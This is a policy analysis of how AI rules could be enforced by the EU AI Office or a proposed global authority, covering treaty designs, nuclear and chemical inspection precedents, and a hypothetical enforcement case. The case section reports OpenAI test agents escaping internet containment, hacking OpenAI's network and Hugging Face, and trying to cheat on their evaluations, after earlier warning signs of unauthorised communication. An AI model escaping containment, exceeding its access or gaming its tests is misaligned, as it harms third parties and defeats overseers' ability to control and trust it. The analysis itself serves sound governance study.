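Hardly any other body could act, either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the laws and policies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Almost every body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on what it found. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. The survey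 is a draft and leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. It also allows for a few evaluation bodies that can act on their findings, so the AI Office may not be the only one.

Enforcement in Brussels might help people in some of those other countries, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. A developer can easily write detailed risk reports for European customers and less detailed ones for everyone else, but a change to the model itself is harder to confine to one market. So a fine for missing paperwork would probably do little outside Europe, while an order to fix a dangerous capability might protect users everywhere.

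The objections to moving quickly are serious. The law on models in testing is unsettled, the procedural rules are new, and the Commission could lose its first case for denying a hearing, even if the developer had broken the law. Washington might also retaliate with tariffs, as President Trump threatened after the Google fine. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks countries without such developers should focus on how people use AI instead.

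These objections apply much more to fines and withdrawals than to requests for information and model tests. An investigation punishes nobody, and without one the Commission has little basis for deciding whether a fine is justified. The Commission should use its investigative powers early and often, and bring its first charges over breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing training summary or an unreported incident. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive, told Help Net Security that he expects something similar, with more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, though he warned that such orders are not always milder.

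Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 how the AI Office works, whether its powers are sufficient, and whether it needs more resources or stronger means of enforcement. By August 2029 the Commission must review the whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency. In both cases it will be assessing itself and reporting to the Parliament and the Council. If it has relied mostly on private dialogues until then, they will have very few decisions to check its account against.

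## Proposals for a global AI authority

The EU's AI Office has power only over models that reach the European market. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several bodies with worldwide reach, but very few of these proposals would let one body both charge a developer and judge the case. Most would have the global body judge governments, which would regulate the developers themselves.

### A treaty run by two governments

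The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

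A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate monitoring and collect reports. An Executive Council would sit above it, with only the United States and China as members at first. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

A government that suspects another of hiding a training run can file a complaint. The suspected government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining government can turn to the Council, which can order an inspection at 24 hours' notice. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. National agencies punish the researchers and organisations involved.

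The Council would often face simpler questions than the AI Office does. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the Council would need to establish how much computing took place, but not whether the model was dangerous.

The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, where it matters most. The Council can act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

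Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to watch each other with their own intelligence services. Their draft also allows any member with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, but in an emergency a government can act before a ruling, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A government that used this clause would itself gather the evidence, make the accusation and carry out the punishment. If that government were the United States or China, it could then veto a finding that it had gone too far.

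### Certifying governments

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of AI met international standards, and leave firms to national regulators. Other states could refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* traces the design to the bodies that set aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering standards.

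Checking a national regulator should take fewer specialists than testing every model. But a country's certificate is weak evidence about any particular model, because a developer can break a good law. If the country lost its certificate, this would also hurt every exporter there that used AI, including those that had followed the rules.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would monitor and certify national regulatory regimes. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips.

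That penalty is plausible because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each controlled nuclear product has six to 59 manufacturers. National regulators would also have only five to ten large developers to watch. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. The import ban would have the least effect on the countries that control the chip supply.

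### Safety institutes as judges

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten leave the main judgement to the safety institutes. An institute or another public body would test models above an agreed computing threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management.

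The institute would therefore both investigate the developer and make the key decision, much as in single-body enforcement. The proposal includes no hearing or appeal. Institutes might also get deep access only to models developed in their own country. In that case, an American institute would judge American models, and other governments would have to trust its results.

Much would depend on who bore the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues review two opposing views. Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe. Since no existing test can certify a model as safe, requiring developers to do so would let an institute stop a model whenever the evidence was inconclusive. That may be right for a catastrophic risk, but it would give the institute so much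 power that the lack of an appeal would become a serious defect.

### An agency with its own adjudicators

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, come closer to single-body enforcement. In their proposal, governments would draw up a convention listing rights that protect people against interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property. An international agency would monitor civilian AI systems, and its own adjudication body would decide whether a system had violated someone's rights and whether enough had been done to prevent it.

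The agency could have several levels of commissions, perhaps with national bodies at the bottom. A lower commission could ask a higher one how to apply a new principle, as national courts in the EU refer questions to the Court of Justice. This would spread the caseload and still allow one interpretation of the rules.

Bajgar and Horenovsky do not specify who would bring the charge. They expect national or EU courts to handle most enforcement against firms. A case would reach the international level mainly if a state broke the convention or failed to protect people, although states could delegate more decisions to the agency.

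Supporters of reopening old cases worry that an advanced AI system might deceive the people judging it. They would let future commissions, with better AI tools, revise old rulings and increase penalties. This might deter deception, but a developer could never be sure that its case was over. Reopening cases only when deception is proven would keep most of the benefit and be fairer.

### The International Criminal Court

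All these plans face the difficulty that arms control treaties bind governments, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, therefore wants treaty drafters to study the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. He does not propose trying AI developers there, because the court has no power over companies and he thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court deal with dangerous AI development.

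The court's prosecutor investigates and brings charges, and its judges decide the cases. They belong to separate parts of one institution, so the arrangement resembles internal separation. However, the judges are much more independent of the prosecutor than the European Commission's decision-makers are of its case teams.

Pearce is most interested in *complementarity*, the principle that the court may take a case only if no state is genuinely dealing with it. In 2013, for example, the judges left the former intelligence chief Abdullah al-Senussi to the Libyan courts, which were already prosecuting him. They kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, partly because the Libyan government could not get custody of him from a militia.

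Applied to AI, the principle would leave a case with the developer's home regulator unless that regulator was unwilling or unable to act. A global authority would then have few cases, which would suit its limited capacity. But it would have to decide whether a national investigation was genuine. If an American regulator cleared an American developer after a quick inquiry, the global authority would have to rule on the good faith of the US government before it could open its own case.

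Pearce also stresses cooperation between states, because a developer's offices, staff and data centres may be in different countries. The criminal court depends on such help and often fails to get it. In 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country despite the court's warrant for his arrest. The judges later found that South Africa had broken its obligations, but could do little about it.

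### Who would hold which power

| Proposal | Investigates | Accuses | Decides | Punishes | Whom the rules bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical Body, with the US and China running their own checks | Any member state | Executive Council | Member states; national agencies for firms and researchers | States |
| Trager and colleagues | International AI Organization | — | The same organisation, through certification | States, through trade restrictions | States |
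| Belfield | International AI Agency | — | The same agency, through certification | States, by withholding chips | States |
| Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | — | National safety institutes | States | States, which must then control developers |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | The agency | — | The agency's adjudication body | Mainly national or EU courts | States, and firms mainly through national law |
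| Pearce's model, the International Criminal Court | Prosecutor | Prosecutor | Judges of the same court | Judges set the sentence and states carry it out | Individuals |

Dashes mark powers that the proposals do not clearly assign. None of the AI proposals gives a global body all three powers to investigate, prosecute and judge developers. To hold all three, Bajgar and Horenovsky's agency would need only the power to bring charges and a wider delegation from states. The International Criminal Court already combines the three functions, but it does not judge companies, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

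### How nuclear and chemical inspections work

Several proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report to the director general, who informs a board of 35 states. The board decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

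A dispute with North Korea tested this procedure in the early 1990s. Inspectors' samples did not match the country's plutonium declaration, and intelligence from other governments pointed to hidden waste sites. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the board found it in breach and referred the case to the Security Council, which in May asked North Korea to cooperate.

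A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, and Scher and colleagues note that these did not stop the weapons programme. The inspectors detected the problem quickly, but the governments above them could not agree on a strong response.

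The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also separates inspectors from decision-makers. Its technical staff gather evidence, and a council of 41 states considers it. The conference of all member states can suspend a country's rights, and the organisation can take serious cases to the UN. Governments must pass laws to punish offenders on their own territory.

In 2018 the members created a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. When Syria did not, the conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15. Tougher measures would have had to pass the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia had a veto.

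Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on challenge inspections but require their Council to agree before one can start, which is a large concession to the two powers. However, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

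Both organisations avoid the main complaint about the European Commission, since their inspectors do not decide the case. However, government representatives decide it, and governments have allies, enemies and trade interests. A developer that feared a biased investigator would therefore have little reason to prefer a vote among diplomats.

### What the EU has that a global body would lack

Pearce points out that EU enforcement is often an exception to the usual limits of treaties. Much of the Commission's strength comes from institutions that a new global body would not have.

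EU regulations such as the AI Act apply in every member state without a separate national law. Since a 1963 judgment of the Court of Justice, people and firms have also been able to rely on clear EU rules in their national courts, a principle known as *direct effect*. A global treaty would have this force only in countries whose constitutions or parliaments granted it.

The EU also has a permanent court whose jurisdiction no member state can refuse. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only with their consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. Finally, EU citizens elect a parliament that helps make the law and can force the whole Commission to resign, whereas no elected body supervises the IAEA or the OPCW.

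### Collecting one fine

Suppose the Commission fines a Californian developer €200 million, and the developer loses its appeal but refuses to pay. It has money in an Irish bank. Under the EU treaties, Ireland must treat the Commission's decision as enforceable. An Irish authority checks only that the decision is genuine, and the Commission can then have the money seized under Irish procedure. The Irish courts may check that the seizure follows the rules, but only the EU's court can suspend it.

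If Ireland refused to help, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine a state that keeps disobeying. In 2021 that court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling about the discipline of judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding.

Suppose a global authority imposes the same fine, but the developer's money is in California and the US government refuses to collect the fine. The authority could sue in an American court, but it would probably lose unless Congress had made the authority's decisions enforceable. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts by itself. That judgment required the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to consular help.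 Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008 without the review.

The authority also could not deduct the fine from funds it pays out, as the Commission can, because it would pay none to the United States. It could ask other members to seize the developer's assets in their countries, which might work against a company with large foreign sales. A company without foreign assets could ignore the fine. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the American face recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

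Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by borrowing from a 1965 convention on investment disputes, to which both the United States and China belong. Each member must enforce the financial part of an arbitration award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. If an AI treaty included the same duty, the authority could collect fines across borders without a union like the EU. But the convention also protects American and Chinese investors abroad, whereas the AI treaty would make both governments collect money from their own leading developers. Either government could also leave the AI treaty.

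Members can keep a product out of their own markets or withhold chips without help from the developer's home state. This is a strong reason to use trade restrictions, as Trager and colleagues and Belfield propose. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included ways to enforce them. An order that members carry out at their own borders would probably be more useful to a global authority than a fine.

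### Who would accept its decisions

The simplest argument for a global authority's legitimacy is that states would have consented to it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with rights that nearly every country already protects, and they think even repressive governments probably do not want AI to violate rights on its own initiative. They admit that governments may see the authority as a threat to their sovereignty, and that adjudicators may extend the rules beyond what states agreed to. They would therefore leave each country some room to interpret the rules.

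Consent would matter much less under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Members outside the Council may suggest amendments, but the Council can change the treaty without their approval. A country that objects can leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Reluctant countries could also face economic sanctions until they joined. A small state might accept these terms to prevent a catastrophe, but it could hardly be said to have freely chosen the rules adopted later.

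Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council as a reflection of who holds power. Fewer decision-makers can also change the rules faster, and other countries might join the Council later. An assembly with equal votes would be easier to justify to the rest of the world, but the United States and China would probably stay out if other countries could outvote them. The assembly would then have no authority over most frontier developers.

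Giving governments equal votes would still not make the authority answerable to the people affected. Someone in Kenya harmed by an American AI model would have to persuade the Kenyan government to raise the matter, and it might refuse if it depended on American aid. Allowing individuals to complain directly, as they can to the European Court of Human Rights, would help more than adding another government representative. It would also bring the authority many more cases.

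Supporters argue that governments would accept policing of their firms more readily from a neutral body than from another state. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict. Pearce adds that no country can review everything a multinational developer does, so a company might break the rules in a lax jurisdiction and sell the result elsewhere. The EU's experience partly supports the argument for neutrality. The US government can call a European fine protectionism, but it would find that charge harder to make against inspectors it had helped appoint.

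A formally neutral body may still not be trusted. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would want to verify compliance themselves, whatever the Technical Body reported. The International Criminal Court has members from every region, but until 2022 everyone it had publicly charged was African, which led to accusations of bias. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. An AI authority would instead mostly accuse firms from the United States and China, the two countries best able to retaliate.

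The argument for neutrality is therefore stronger for inspections than for punishment. Each power might want a trusted outsider to confirm that the other was keeping its promises, but has no obvious reason to want that outsider to fine its own companies.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither government was close to accepting a global enforcer. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later President Trump chose a voluntary approach at home. He and six technology companies signed an accord that relies on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

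China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. But in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China insisted on respect for national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. Another exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue.

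These steps resemble the transparency and confidence-building measures in the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. A channel for reporting incidents might help one government learn sooner about an escaped AI agent from the other's territory, but by itself it would not give anyone the right to inspect the developer.

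## One frontier AI case under three designs

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests by finding the answers elsewhere, and a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but none from OpenAI's customers.

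Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In an update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was checking its findings and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing how the models had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

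That limit matters because the trouble started earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed.

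### A hypothetical charge

The rest of this case is hypothetical and implies nothing about whether OpenAI broke any actual law. Suppose a treaty requires developers to contain the models they test, and to stop testing when they have evidence that containment is failing. A global authority charges a developer whose conduct matched OpenAI's account. The developer admits that its agents broke in, but argues that the warnings in May looked minor at the time and that nobody who saw them could have predicted an attack on another company.

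| Step | Single body without separation | Internal separation | Split enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | The authority's leaders | The authority's leaders, who may not sit on the later panel | A judge on call, at the authority's request |
| Disputes over evidence | The case team | A panel of officials from outside the case | The tribunal |
| Charge | The case team, with the leaders' approval | The case team, with the leaders' approval | The authority, which files the case with the tribunal |
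| Decision | The same leaders, on the case team's draft | The panel | The tribunal |
| Appeal | The developer can go to court | The developer can go to court | Either side can go to a higher court |

None of the three designs would have protected Hugging Face. The authority would not have learned who was responsible until 21 July, eight days after the attack and two days after OpenAI began stopping the tests. A duty to report unauthorised behaviour by agents might have alerted the authority at the end of May, and it would work equally well under any of the designs.

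The most useful first order in July would require the developer to preserve the agents' logs, the staff's messages and the model itself. Without the model, nobody could later check whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI says it quarantined the main model's weights, but another developer might delete them. A single body could send this order within hours, while a judge might need a day or two. That delay is short, but it would be long enough for a determined developer to destroy evidence.

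The designs differ more in how they handle evidence. Suppose an outside expert told the case team that the signs in May looked like routine glitches. This opinion would help the developer more than anything else in the file. In a single body without separation, the case team decides whether the developer may see it, even though it weakens the team's own charge.

The decision depends on what the developer should have foreseen, and hindsight bias is hard to avoid because everyone involved now knows what the agents did. Under the single-body design, the body's leaders also declared publicly in July that the tests were dangerous, and they may find it hard to accept in the final decision that the danger was difficult to see in May. A panel or tribunal would also know about the attack, but would have no earlier statement of its own to defend.

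The final decision would come late in any case. If it took five years, the average for the European Commission's competition cases, the authority would decide in 2031 whether the developer had misread the warnings of May 2026.

### Twelve developers and 36 investigators

The numbers in this example are invented. Twelve developers each give the authority reason to open three inquiries a year, and each inquiry takes two staff-years, so the 36 inquiries need 72 staff-years. The authority has 36 investigators, so it finishes 18 inquiries a year, and the backlog grows by 18. After two years, 36 inquiries are waiting, and the whole staff would need two more years to clear them if no new ones arrived.

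If the authority opens only one inquiry in three, it has 12 a year, which take 24 staff-years. The backlog stops growing, and the remaining 12 staff-years are enough to finish six old cases a year.

The number of incoming cases depends mostly on whether the authority may decline a case or leave it to a national regulator. A licensing rule would remove that choice. If each developer released four models a year and needed approval for each, the authority would have to examine 48 applications. At half a staff-year each, these would take 24 staff-years and leave enough staff time for only six inquiries. The European Commission had the same problem with notifications in the 1960s.

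Clearer rules reduce the effort per case because fewer inquiries depend on expert judgement. If they halved the work to one staff-year per inquiry, 36 investigators could finish all 36 inquiries in a year.

Separating the judges from the investigators adds work, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose three of the 12 inquiries lead to a charge, and arguing and judging each charge before a separate tribunal takes two extra staff-years. The total rises from 24 staff-years to 30, which is still within the authority's capacity. The extra work stays small as long as most inquiries end without a charge.

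Hiring more people is the simplest way to handle more cases, but governments have to agree to pay for them. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the EU AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

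A selective authority must choose which reports to pursue before it knows much about them, a risk that the arithmetic leaves out. In late May, OpenAI's own staff did not see where the agents' behaviour was leading. An authority that received a report about it could easily have put that report among the two-thirds it never opened. It could reduce this risk by giving every report a quick check. At two weeks each, checking all 36 would take less than two staff-years.

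### Wrongful findings and missed breaches

This example also uses invented numbers. The authority brings charges in 100 cases, of which 70 involve real breaches and 30 are unfounded. A separate tribunal clears 24 of the 30 innocent developers but also clears seven of the 70 guilty ones. An in-house panel clears only 12 of the innocent developers and none of the guilty ones. Every developer that loses then appeals, and a court corrects half the wrongful findings.

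| | Separate tribunal | In-house panel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful findings | 6 | 18 |
| Missed breaches | 7 | 0 |
| Total errors before appeal | 13 | 18 |
| Wrongful findings after appeal | 3 | 9 |
| Total errors after appeal | 10 | 9 |

The tribunal makes fewer mistakes than the panel before appeals, but slightly more remain afterwards. A developer that escaped punishment has no reason to appeal, so the court corrects only wrongful punishments and the tribunal's seven missed breaches remain.

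Wrongful findings and missed breaches probably aren't equally bad, so a simple count of errors can mislead. After appeals, the tribunal leaves six fewer wrongful findings than the panel but seven more missed breaches. It therefore does less harm only if a missed breach is less than 6/7 as harmful as a wrongful finding. If the authority could also appeal, and the court corrected half the missed breaches, the tribunal would leave 3.5 more of them than the panel on average. It would then do less harm as long as a missed breach was less than about 1.7 times as harmful as a wrongful finding. The case for a separate tribunal is therefore a good deal stronger if the authority can appeal too.

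Real cases would be less neat than this example, which assumes that 30 charges are unfounded. The FTC's record shows how hard it is to tell a biased panel from a careful prosecutor. A prosecutor who expected a strict tribunal would probably also bring fewer weak cases, leaving the tribunal fewer innocent developers to clear.

When harm may be irreversible, missing a breach is sometimes, but not always, worse than wrongly finding one. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can break into other companies' systems. If the authority wrongly allows the release, it cannot get the weights back. If it wrongly blocks the release, the developer loses months and perhaps its lead over competitors. That loss can be serious, and a court cannot fully restore a lost lead, but money can make up for much of it.

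Punishment is different because the break-in is already over. Letting a guilty developer off weakens the deterrent for everyone, but does not by itself release a dangerous model. A wrongful finding imposes a large fine on an innocent company, damages its reputation, and may discourage other developers from reporting incidents. So the authority can reasonably act on weak evidence to stop a danger and still require strong evidence before it punishes anyone.

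### The order about WhatsApp

Competition law already makes this distinction by allowing interim measures on less evidence than a final decision needs. In June 2026 the European Commission used this power in a case about AI. Meta lets businesses connect their systems to its messaging service, WhatsApp, and AI companies had used this to offer their chatbots there. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 50 million people who used ChatGPT this way. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, leaving only its own, Meta AI.

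The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December and told Meta in February that it was considering an urgent order. In March Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee amounted to another ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Such an order requires an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, but the infringement need only be shown "at first sight", according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission will have to meet the full standard of proof for its final decision, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* points out.

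The Commission issued its order just over six months after opening the case, which is quick by its standards, but the ban or the fee had already been in force for almost five months. Italy's competition authority had issued its own order on 24 December, about a month after widening an existing investigation to cover the new policy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes much of the Commission's delay to its procedure, since an urgent order requires largely the same steps as a full case, including access to the file and an oral hearing. According to Paul, Weiss (2025), one reform under discussion would allow urgent orders without a full hearing. That would save time, but the company would lose part of its defence at the stage when the evidence against it is weakest.

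Fear of losing in court may explain why the Commission rarely uses the power. In 2001 it issued an urgent order against IMS Health, a supplier of data on drug sales. Within months the EU's judges suspended the order because they seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission later withdrew it. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this defeat probably deterred the Commission from using the power again for nearly two decades. The Commission issued its next urgent order in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom, and then none until the Meta case.

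Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May report that the company appealed to the General Court in August. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, expect the appeal to test how the Commission uses the power. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a separate dispute with the Commission over access for AI assistants on Android phones, in which Google appealed to the same court and asked for urgent relief.

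*Act First, Learn Later*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, objects to the whole approach. It notes that authorities in Italy, Turkey and Brazil also acted against Meta before a final decision had established harm, and argues that such orders "front-load the costs of being wrong". This is true, since Meta will have carried its competitors' chatbots for nothing if the Commission is wrong. But if the Commission is right, waiting might have let some of those competitors go out of business before it decided.

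The critics have a stronger point about how long the order lasts. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the competition commissioner says it will remain in place until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest. AI assistants will have changed so much by then that this "interim" order may matter more than the final decision.

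### Different people for urgent orders and punishment

Ribera also said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its policy, and in the same remarks promised that the main investigation would take account of all of Meta's arguments. The Commission published the full text of the order in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fees restored real access. The Commission will have to consider at least some of these arguments again when it decides whether Meta broke the law.

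Officials have to form a first opinion of a case to issue an urgent order, and there is nothing improper about that. But once they have stated that opinion publicly and made a company act on it, they are badly placed to consider the same question afresh three years later. This is the best reason to have someone else decide on punishment, and it applies even if the officials are entirely honest.

A tribunal that made every decision would be too slow in an emergency unless its judges were always available and already understood the technology. A reasonable compromise would let the authority stop a test or a release on its own for, say, 14 days. A judge would then have to confirm the order or let it lapse, and different judges would later decide whether to punish the developer. The authority could still act quickly, and its mistaken orders would usually last two weeks instead of three years.

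This plan has two weaknesses. A judge with only 14 days to study a frontier model may simply trust the authority, making the confirmation a formality. The judge should therefore be able to call an independent expert. The plan also assumes that a pause does little harm, which depends on what the authority orders. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice. An order to delay a release similarly keeps things as they are, but an order to withdraw a model can cut off hospitals and companies that already rely on it. The authority should have to persuade a judge before ordering a withdrawal, unless the danger is immediate.

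### Few firms and short-lived models

A dozen developers are few enough for the authority's staff to know each of them well. This makes inquiries faster, because staff already know how each company runs its tests. But if a developer faces several inquiries, staff start each new one with an impression from the last. A tribunal would also see the same developers repeatedly, though less often, since most inquiries never reach it.

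It would also be very hard to find out whether such an authority was biased. Ohlhausen's study of the FTC covered 145 cases, and even those did not settle the question. At three charges a year, a global authority would need almost 50 years to accumulate that many. Its founders could not plan to start with a single body and separate the roles later if the data showed bias, because the data would come too late.

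Models also change much faster than an authority can decide a case. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that faster AI development would probably weaken enforcement, since a fine several years later may not undo the damage. An order that names one model is of little use once the developer has trained the next. The authority should therefore aim its orders at practices, for example by banning tests of hacking ability unless someone outside the test team monitors them. A final decision on how a company handles warnings would still be useful after the model is gone, because the company will receive other warnings.

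### Secret evidence and evaluators with clients

Much of the evidence in the hypothetical case could not be made public. The agents' logs contain Hugging Face's private data, the developer's trade secrets, and working attack methods, some of which might still succeed against other companies. If the authority got some of its evidence from an intelligence service, that service's government might refuse to let even the developer see it.

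Secrecy does the most harm when the investigators also decide the case, because nobody outside the authority tests the secret evidence before the first decision. An independent tribunal can at least read that evidence. In some national security cases, British courts also appoint a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the person excluded from it. After seeing the material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person. This is a severe handicap in a technical dispute, because the developer's engineers might know at once why a log was misleading, but the advocate could not ask them. A decision to punish should therefore not rest mainly on evidence that the developer has never seen, although an urgent order sometimes may.

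Finding independent experts may be harder still. Few organisations can work out why a swarm of agents attacked another company, and developers are among their obvious clients. METR and Redwood published their own 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had said in July that it would also draw on their assessment for its own account. Nothing suggests that this influenced their findings. But if they gave evidence in the hypothetical case, the authority could object that they had helped the accused developer, and the developer could object if they had since worked for the authority.

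The ECB's rule that its investigators must not have supervised the bank in the previous two years would be difficult to copy, because there are so few qualified evaluators that it might exclude nearly all of them. A more practical rule would let evaluators who had advised the developer give evidence if they disclosed the work and who paid for it, but bar them from any part in the decision. The authority should also set the investigation's scope itself. OpenAI's limit of 7 to 13 July was reasonable for a study of how the agents behaved during the attack. But the hypothetical charge is about what the developer knew in May, so the authority would have to have its own evaluators examine the logs from that month.
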